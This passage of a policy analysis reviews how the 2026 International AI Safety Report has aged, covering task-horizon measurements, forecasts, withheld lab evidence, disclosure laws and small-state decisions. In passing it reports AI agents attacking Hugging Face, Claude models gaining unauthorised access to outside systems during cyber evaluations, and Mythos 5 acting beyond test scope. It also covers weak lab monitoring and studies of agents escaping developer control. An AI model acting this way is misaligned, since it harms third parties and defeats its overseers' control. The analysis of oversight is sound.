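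Data from inside the labs suggest that the gap is large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, whereas METR's tasks suggest a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. He uses a combined benchmark score to extrapolate METR's chart to newer models, and gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, he gets 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes.

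Naam's ratios are open to question because he compares the companies' data with an extrapolation rather than with METR's measurements. He also acknowledges objections that the benchmark score may be a poor guide, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the gap matters more than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. The correction works for claims about well-specified software tasks, but not for estimating how much of a tax inspector's day AI can take over.

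### What AI "cannot" do

The 2026 Report has a table of five things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. It is easy to copy into a briefing, but it is probably the part of the Report that needs the most care a year later. Unlike claims about what AI can do, which rarely become false, each entry holds only until a better model can do the task.

The list includes independently executing multi-day projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Together with METR's November results, this is enough to drop the unqualified statement for well-specified software and research tasks. The word "independently" still matters somewhat, because OpenAI's system works under human direction, and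 people at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

The list also includes mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. For mathematics, this is now wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, accompanied by the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, leaves little doubt that the proof is correct. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six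 months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than among human results, so a faster search for counterexamples does not explain most of what AI has resolved.

Bengio and colleagues were not careless in writing that sentence, because most of this happened after June 2026, when the Report had been out for about four months. The part about science needs separate evidence, because a computer can check a proof but somebody has to test a new idea in biology in a laboratory.

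The other three items are harder to update, because METR's software tasks don't test them. One is producing text free of false statements "with very high reliability". The table gives no threshold for this reliability, and an error rate that is fine for drafting speeches may be unacceptable for benefit decisions. A ministry has to decide what rate it can tolerate before it can say whether the item still holds.

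Household robotics is another example. Bengio and colleagues already qualified their claim about it. They wrote that systems could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, and that unusual objects and unexpected events still caused trouble. A fast increase in the length of software tasks that AI can complete is not evidence that these problems have been solved.

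The last item is models' weaker performance in languages with much less digital presence than English. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Because this item is a comparison, it can stay true even as models become much more useful in those languages. If a model improves in both English and Amharic, the gap may remain, but the Amharic version may have become good enough for a public service. A government therefore needs to know both the size of the gap and how well the model performs in the language it would use.

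| The 2026 Report's "cannot" | How to use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independently execute multi-day projects | Replace. AI can complete some well-specified tasks worth several days, but people still direct and judge open-ended projects |
| Write without false statements, with very high reliability | Date it to late 2025, set a threshold and look for a newer test |
| Do useful robotic tasks such as household work | Date it to late 2025, and don't infer progress from software results |
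| Solve mathematics and science problems that need novel insight | Drop it for mathematics, and check the science separately |
| Perform as well in languages with little digital presence | Treat it as a claim about the gap with English, and check the level in the language concerned |

A similar example with higher stakes is the Report's statement that current systems, meaning those of late 2025, lack the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A break-in is not a permanent escape, so the attack does not prove the statement wrong, but it is reason enough to find a newer assessment before repeating the statement to a minister.

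### The forecasts for 2030

Bengio and colleagues projected that, if the trend continued, AI systems would have an 80% success rate on software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028 and on tasks lasting several days by 2030. The arithmetic is sound, since a 30-minute horizon in December 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in spring 2028 and three eight-hour days in early 2029.

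Progress has been faster than forecast. On METR's tasks, the best models already have a time horizon of about a working week at 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about seven hours at 80%, while Naam's extrapolation gives nearly 27 hours. By either estimate, the several-hour forecast has come true early. The several-day forecast may already have come true, or may do so in 2027. But both forecasts concern tasks like METR's, and Bengio and colleagues warned that 80% success probably falls short of what many professions require.

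The Report's slow procedure doesn't explain all of this, because forecasters who work faster made the same mistake. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March 5, she had written that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". The November result is close to the top of her range.

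The forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, are also difficult to use, because they may refer to different problems from the score given elsewhere in the Report. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, experts gave a 50% chance that models would score 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5's score as about 25%, but they describe FrontierMath as a mix of olympiad, graduate and research-level problems, with no undergraduate tier. An official who wants to check the forecast needs a current score from Epoch AI for the same group of problems. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, though not a FrontierMath score, makes a forecast about undergraduate-level problems much less informative about the limits of what models can do.

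The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 cover a much wider range. Progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible without giving them probabilities. In the first, gains level off after 2025, and by 2030 AI systems can quickly do tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. Progress has not stalled so far. The software tasks that AI systems can complete have gone from ones that take people hours to ones that take days, and the mathematics results also show continued gains. A plateau could still come later, but a slowdown seems more likely than a halt that has already begun.

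In the "progress continues" scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings from METR's November result. Two doublings take about seven months at the recent rate and about 14 at the old rate, so AI systems could do month-long software tasks by mid-2027 or early 2028. But the scenario also assumes that they can do a wide range of professional work with little supervision, and the data from OpenAI and Google suggest this is much further off.

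In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates partly because AI contributes more and more to its own development. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence for this "mixed". In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and skilled generalist forecasters 8%, that six years of progress would happen in two. There is more evidence now, but outsiders cannot check all of it. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that planned for all four scenarios equally in February should now give less weight to the first and more to the last two.

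### Claims that have aged well

The Report's warnings about tests have held up better than its figures. Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems do in controlled tests and in practice. They also called AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that systems do very well on some hard tasks and poorly on some easier ones. The 2026 data support both points. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Sayash Kapoor, one of the Report's writers, said he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

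Even the claim that AI is weak at judgement needs updating. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier were clearly below it. In December 2026, AI was still weaker at judgement than at coding, but "AI has no judgement" was already a poor summary.

Explanations also remain valid as the Report ages. Its account of how developers train a model, why they withhold information or how a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one does not depend on which system is currently the best. Claims about safeguards age less predictably, because a developer may fix a weakness within weeks, or an attacker may find a way around a defence that worked in a published test. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent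 harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses.

### Key Updates and the case for slow review

Bengio's team partly corrects for the report's age by publishing Key Updates between annual editions. The First Key Update, published in October 2025, said that AI was moving too fast for one publication a year, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. It covered new training techniques that let models reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and what this meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI. The Second Key Update followed in November 2025 and covered risk management and technical safeguards, including better ways to train safer models and monitor what they produce.

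Both updates were useful, but they came late and close together. The 2025 Report was nine months old when the first appeared. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows more than fivefold in nine months, and even one that doubles every seven months grows more than twofold. Each update also covers only part of the Report's subject, so readers still had to check claims on other topics themselves.

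Neither update is much help to a reader of the 2026 Report, because both came out before the Report's evidence cut-off. An official should look on the Report's website for any Key Update published after February 2026 and check whether it covers the claim in question.

A good argument for slow review is that quickly published numbers are often wrong. Less than six months after publishing its figure for GPT-5, METR raised it by 55%. It also cut its figure for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements. A ministry that reacted to every new point on METR's chart would have had to revise its briefings repeatedly, sometimes for models that had not changed.

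The time-horizon example supports this argument only in part. Review did not stop the Report from using a figure that METR was about to revise, since the new estimate came out after the cut-off and five days before publication, but it did add judgement. Bengio and colleagues explained that METR's tasks leave out much of the messiness of real work, and they gave the stricter 80% figure the most prominence. This advice was still sound a year later, and a reader who had only seen the chart would have missed it.

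Bengio and colleagues write that reviews of AI's capabilities, including their own, are "static snapshots" of a fast-moving field, and that nobody maintains a single, complete and continuously updated account. A government can get newer figures from sources that publish faster, but it has to do more of the checking itself.

The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. If the next one keeps to this schedule, it will appear in early 2027 with evidence up to about the end of 2026, including METR's November update and the autumn's mathematical proofs. Until then, an official who quotes a capability figure from the 2026 Report should give the date of the test, not the date of the Report. For example, the statement "In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete 25-minute software tasks about 80% of the time" will still be true in 2030.

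## What is missing because it was never published

An official can allow for the age of a claim only if the Report includes it. Bengio and colleagues review published research, but companies and governments keep much of what they know about frontier AI to themselves, and even a careful reading of the literature cannot make up for that.

The 2026 Report notes in its first section, as one of the evidence gaps, that outsiders know little about how companies train models, evaluate them and use them internally. Its chapter on risk management gives training data as an example. Researchers have shown that filtering this data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats, but an auditor cannot tell whether a developer did this if the developer does not disclose what it trained the model on. The Report also says that researchers have too little access to people's real conversations with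 chatbots and AI companions to study properly how these products affect their users.

An official reading such passages learns that evidence is missing, but not whether it would have changed a conclusion. Several cases from 2026 give some idea of whether it would have, because someone with access later described what the public had not seen.

### Models at work inside the labs

Internal deployment is the part of frontier AI that outsiders find hardest to follow. On July 15, 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was a model it called Model 2, which it used internally and had not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed this a month later and rated Model 2 slightly above Mythos 5 overall, ahead in some areas and behind in others. An analyst who followed only Anthropic's releases would have taken Mythos 5 for its best model. The gap between the two was small, but nobody outside the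 company could have known that before the report.

METR later obtained the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls this one of the most useful dates in METR's work at the company because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Trends based on public models, including most of those in the Report, lag behind the trend inside the labs by an interval outsiders usually can't measure.

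A model used inside a company may have access to the company's code and computers, so its risks differ from those of a public chatbot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study examined whether AI agents inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The study began on February 16, 13 days after the 2026 Report came out, so the next full edition will be the first that can use it.

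More often, the public has only the company's word. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its then-unreleased Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in cyber security and agentic coding. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported the announcement under a headline about a "critical" threshold. OpenAI had run the tests, set the threshold and decided what to announce. If it had announced nothing, a reviewer of the literature would have had no reason to look for these findings.

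### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report contains the best-documented example of how unpublished evidence can change a judgement. In one section, Anthropic argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR reviewed that section in October, using the internal version of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them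 to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A ministry that studied the whole public version would therefore have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, as would professors summarising it for the next edition of the Report. Neither could have discovered the mistake by reading more. They can now cite METR's judgement, but without the examples they can't say what is wrong with the monitoring or how serious the problem is.

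METR's review was fairly lightweight and drew only on the internal report, so METR could not establish whether that report was complete. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback did not change any of their conclusions.

The terms were already changing in the same month, when Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. Since August, METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with the company's researchers. Anthropic could decline individual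 requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

METR saw far more evidence this time but could publish far less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

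Among other differences, the public version of Anthropic's report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling, while the internal version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader could easily have taken the public wording, though not false, to mean 1.3. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

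Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as three. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Officials cannot narrow METR's range, because much of the evidence that might help is redacted. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

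The unpublished evidence on both the monitoring and the speed of research was less reassuring than the published version. Two examples from one company's report don't establish a general pattern. But outsiders can make this comparison only for developers that, like Anthropic, let them examine unpublished evidence.

### What the US government learned first

The US government sometimes gets information from a developer well before other governments do. The public knew that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in the summer of 2026, since a limited release is hard to hide. But what American officials learned in the time they had asked for was not published, and most other governments had no right to the results. The White House did not publish its evaluation framework either, so a ministry abroad cannot tell what standard an American assessment uses.

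The most serious case came at the end of the year. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately and testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The rest of the world heard about them on December 2, 2026, when American agencies published two notices. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately explain the difference.

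Three days later the two companies confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but they did not name any affected algorithm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. According to The Rupture Brief, they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have also restricted access to the research.

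Governments outside the United States have been told enough to act, but not enough to act efficiently. The statement makes clear that the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems to it by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than before. Any ministry can do the same, but a country with few cryptographers cannot replace everything at once. Without knowing which algorithms are weak, it cannot tell, as the US government presumably can, whether to start with its tax records, its identity cards or its diplomatic messages.

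### Who has the missing fact

The International AI Safety Report presents missing information differently depending on who has it. It usually describes things nobody has measured as evidence gaps, and most sections on individual risks have a passage with that title. One example is the long-term effects of AI companions, since few studies have followed users for long and researchers do not agree on how to define human autonomy in this setting.

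When a developer has the information, the Report often has to rely on what the developer chose to publish. Such a source is one-sided, and an asterisk marks it if the company wrote it. Claims about how well a company monitors its own models are likely to rest on sources of this kind.

Information that only some governments have usually leaves no trace in published work. An official who read everything in print about AI and encryption in November 2026 would have found nothing marked as missing. The report's writers cannot list a gap they don't know about, and a nominee who does know may not be allowed to tell them.

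| Who has the fact | How the gap shows in the Report | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A stated evidence gap | Long-term effects of AI companions | New research |
| The developer | A company source without an outside check, or a general remark that companies disclose little | How well a lab monitors its own agents | An outside evaluator with access, or a duty to disclose |
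| Some governments | Usually silence | Which encryption algorithms are weak | Publication, or an agreement to share |

Many gaps don't fit into one row. Evidence on AI companions is lacking partly because long studies are lacking and partly because companies hold the conversation records. The cryptographic weaknesses moved through the whole table within months. At first nobody knew of them, then two companies did, then the US government, and by December the public knew that they existed.

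A company may also have the records without knowing what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the set-up was misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

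The fourth incident therefore took place before the 2026 Report came out and went unnoticed for about seven months. If Bengio had asked Anthropic about such incidents in January, the company could have answered honestly and still been wrong. Anthropic disclosed a similar oversight in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, mentions an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A right to demand documents from a company would not have revealed either problem sooner, because someone first had to look for it.

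A lack of public reports about a danger is sometimes evidence that the danger is absent. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is reasonable for a model that outsiders have been using for months, because some of them would probably have noticed. The same argument fails for Model 2, which no outsider was using. When the Report does not mention a danger, officials may want to ask whether people outside the company could have seen it before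 drawing any conclusion.

### What developers now disclose

The public record has nevertheless grown a great deal, partly because of the companies themselves. Anthropic's 186-page August report includes a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Anthropic also appears to have published unflattering material. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, lists sections about training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and about agents that had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Academic researchers could not have discovered most of this independently.

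This kind of openness can mislead readers who compare companies, because a developer that investigates its incidents and publishes the results will have more publicly known incidents than one that does neither. If Anthropic appears in the next edition's examples of failure more often than some of its competitors, it may only be because Anthropic looked harder for problems.

Incidents are best documented when both the tester and the developer report on them. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute described how Mythos 5 had behaved in its cyber security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, together with a new report from the institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model had taken actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Testers and developers have different reasons to look good,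 so readers can be fairly confident where their accounts agree. The International AI Safety Report can rarely draw on two such accounts of the same event.

Laws are a newer source of published information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Governments that have not passed such laws can still read the published documents, and the Report can draw on them too.

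Some of what the law requires companies to disclose still doesn't reach the public. Under SB 53, developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a subject on which Bengio and colleagues found little information. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. California's government therefore gets information that only the developer had before, which helps Californians but not other countries. The documents that are published are still the company's own account, although a legal ban on false statements gives the company a stronger reason to be accurate. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues thought the new transparency and incident reporting rules might help policymakers but were too recent for anyone to know how much.

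### When secrecy is justified

Some of what companies and governments withhold should stay secret. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods in December, attackers could have used them against systems that will take years to replace. Withholding the methods harms other countries less than it might have, because the remedy is public and works whichever algorithm is weak. The companies also had a reason to disclose something quickly because, as they pointed out, labs outside the United States may make the same discoveries.

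Anthropic's redactions in November are harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. Someone worried about a race between the labs might want such details kept private, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

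Officials could judge any secret by whether governments can protect people without knowing it. Governments largely can without knowing the cryptographic methods, but this is less clear for the examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. Publishing the exact weaknesses might help someone exploit them, but Anthropic could have disclosed in August what kind of weaknesses the monitoring had and how serious they were, probably with little harm.

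### Could the panel see confidential evidence?

One possible remedy is to show confidential evidence to the Report's writers or its Expert Advisory Panel. Outside experts already see such evidence elsewhere. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages missing from the public text. Some people close to the Report may also know more than they can write, since most of its secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation.

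The panel is poorly suited to handling secret information, however. Most of its members are officials who answer to their own governments, and China has a nominee while the United States no longer does. The US government, or a lab that consults it, seems very unlikely to give such a group the details of a weakness in widely used encryption. Companies would find a smaller group with security clearances more acceptable, but its members would probably come from the few countries that already have access. Countries without access, such as Rwanda and Chile, would then be asked to trust a text on the word of experts from countries such as Britain.

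Using confidential evidence would also make the Report less open. Anyone can now look up a source the Report cites and decide whether it supports the claim, but readers could not do this for claims based on confidential evidence. Companies would probably also want a say in how the writers used their information, as Anthropic did when it kept the right to veto METR's October review. At present they can only comment on a draft, and Bengio can ignore their comments. Gaining evidence that readers could not see would not justify giving a developer power over the wording.

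An easier arrangement would leave confidential material with evaluators such as METR and have the Report cite their published conclusions and what they disclose about redactions. The writers would need to explain who chose the evaluator, what it saw and whether the company could block publication. They could also borrow METR's table of evidence it could and could not discuss. Each chapter could list what the writers requested from companies and governments but did not receive. Nobody would have to reveal anything confidential, and the Report would state some gaps it now omits, so other governments could ask about them. A panel member could propose this while the team is still planning the next edition.

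## Checking the Report against a country's own decisions

Even a recent, well-sourced claim doesn't help a ministry if it has no bearing on the ministry's decisions. Very few governments will ever decide whether a company may release a frontier model, but many more will decide whether to buy a chatbot for the tax office or what to tell head teachers about homework.

The UN Development Programme examines decisions of this kind in *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on workshops and meetings with eleven countries and territories. A companion paper on Trinidad and Tobago describes governments that must make choices about AI in public services with limited resources. The 2026 Report helps much more with some of these choices than with others.

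### Which decisions the Report informs

| Decision | What the 2026 Report offers | What the ministry has to find out itself |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | An account of frontier risks that no single government wrote | Which commitments suit the country |
| Cyber defence | Evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks | Which national systems are exposed, and who responds |
| Labour policy | Early signs of falling demand for junior staff in some occupations, such as writing | Which jobs the country has, and which employers use AI |
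| Education | Early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and that it undermines some exams | What pupils do with AI, and what teachers can supervise |
| Regulation | A survey of what developers do and what a few jurisdictions require | Which rules the country can enforce, and on whom |
| Procurement | Evidence that test scores overstate practical usefulness | How well a product does the office's own work |

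The Report is probably most useful to a foreign ministry. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models by November 20, 2026. Another 17 states had endorsed a call from a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Three days later, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports, Macron argued that market access should depend on accepting the French text's principles. A diplomat advising on whether to sign needs to know how plausible a loss of control is and how well anyone can test for it, and the 2026 Report covers both.

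The 2026 Report's evidence on regulation mostly concerns developers. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks, and a few jurisdictions began turning such practices into law. A country without a frontier lab has few developers to regulate, but it does have banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. Rules for them often concern discrimination and data protection, which the Report largely leaves out.

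The Report offers useful warnings but few answers to a ministry buying software. It cites three studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. Two are marked with an asterisk as industry sources, and the third looked at software development in the public sector. The Report also cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them more productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between measured and perceived productivity is a good reason to time a trial instead of relying on staff impressions.

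### What the 2026 Report left out

The 2026 Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks, though these issues are on a small state's agenda. In his foreword, Bengio explains that a rigorous review can be especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities because uncertainty there is high, and that a narrower scope avoids overlap with other efforts such as the UN's scientific panel. The Report also cites the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park, which singled out risks at the frontier. But the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the mandate could have supported a wider report.

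A footnote gives the four dropped subjects as examples, and there are others. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* lists the systemic risks in the 2025 Report, including the global divide in AI research and development, and market concentration with its "single points of failure". Neither has its own section in the 2026 Report, where the systemic risks are labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Losing these two subjects may matter more to a government without a frontier lab than losing copyright, because both concern its dependence on a few foreign companies. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, writes in another foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power", but the table of contents doesn't list that subject.

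The narrower scope seems reasonable because it lets an international team concentrate on what small governments cannot study themselves. A ministry's own auditors can check the systems it uses for bias or privacy breaches, but they cannot test an unreleased model's answers about pathogens.

This works only if someone else reviews the rest. A large country has regulators and universities that publish on privacy and discrimination every year, but a country without them has to rely on the ageing 2025 Report or on whatever the UN panel produces. An official can still use the 2025 edition to understand how a problem such as bias arises, but should look for newer evidence on anything that changes quickly, such as energy use or copyright law.

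For example, participants in a 2026 workshop set out Caribbean parliamentary priorities in a statement published by CPA UK, the British branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. They called for AI governance that is rights-based, environmentally sustainable and responsive to the circumstances of small island states, drawing on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and on Caribbean policy frameworks. The 2026 Report would not help a member of parliament with the environmental part, because it no longer covers that subject.

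### What the language studies measured

Much of the 2026 Report's material on local conditions is in a short passage on languages and cultures. The scores it cites, 79% for questions about the United States and 12% for questions about Ethiopia, come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test that covers 16 countries and regions.

Native speakers from each place suggested questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. The researchers turned these into 500 templates, inserted the name of each country or region, and had native speakers translate them. Usually, five people from each place then answered each question. A model's answer counted as correct if any of these people had given it. The researchers tested 16 models and averaged the results.

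| Place | Language of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69% |
| Iran | Persian | 51% |
| North Korea | Korean | 42% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12% |

Bengio and colleagues don't mention that the models answered questions about the United States in English and questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The 12% therefore reflects both weak knowledge of Ethiopia and a weak command of Amharic. When Myung and colleagues asked about Ethiopia in English, the models did better. That helps an Ethiopian official who works in English, but not a citizen who speaks only Amharic.

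The averages also include some weak models. Scores for GPT-4, the best model in the study, differed by at most 57 percentage points between any two places, while the American and Ethiopian averages are 67 points apart. Some scores may be too low, because the automatic marking could miss correct answers in an unexpected form. But many of the errors were real. Reviewers who examined a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypes, and GPT-4 named a famous Azerbaijani basketball player who does not exist.

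The results are more encouraging for Spanish-speaking Latin America, since GPT-4's scores for Spain and Mexico differed by only about four points. But a shared language does not always help this much, as GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea.

The 2026 Report also cites *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), a study of 83 languages that ran models such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on 22 sets of tests, including question answering, translation and summarising. No single test covered all 83 languages. One reading test exists in 122 languages, but *MEGAVERSE* used only 22 of them, none from sub-Saharan Africa.

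Bengio and colleagues cite this study for the claim that models do worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or limited digital resources. The individual tests broadly support this claim, although script is only part of the explanation. On one language-understanding test, models did nearly as well in Greek, which has its own script, as in English, but worse in Swahili, which uses the Latin script. On another, none of the models did well in Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes. A Peruvian ministry could therefore find that a model works well in Spanish but poorly in Quechua.

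The study's ranking of language families is much weaker evidence. It puts Germanic languages at the top and places the Bantu and Afro-Asiatic families, which include Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, well below the average. But Ahuja and colleagues adjusted each family's score for how often they had tested it:

adjusted score = (the family's share of all experiments) × (its average score)

Basque averaged 0.54 across ten experiments, and the Iranian languages averaged 0.31 across 320. After the adjustment, Basque had 0.003 and the Iranian languages 0.05, so the Iranian languages ranked higher despite their worse results. A family can rank low in this list because models handle it badly or because the researchers seldom tested it.

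Ahuja and colleagues also found signs that most of the models they checked had seen test questions during training, which would inflate the models' scores. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, but the 2026 Report cites the study without the asterisk it uses to mark industry sources, perhaps because the study appeared at an academic conference.

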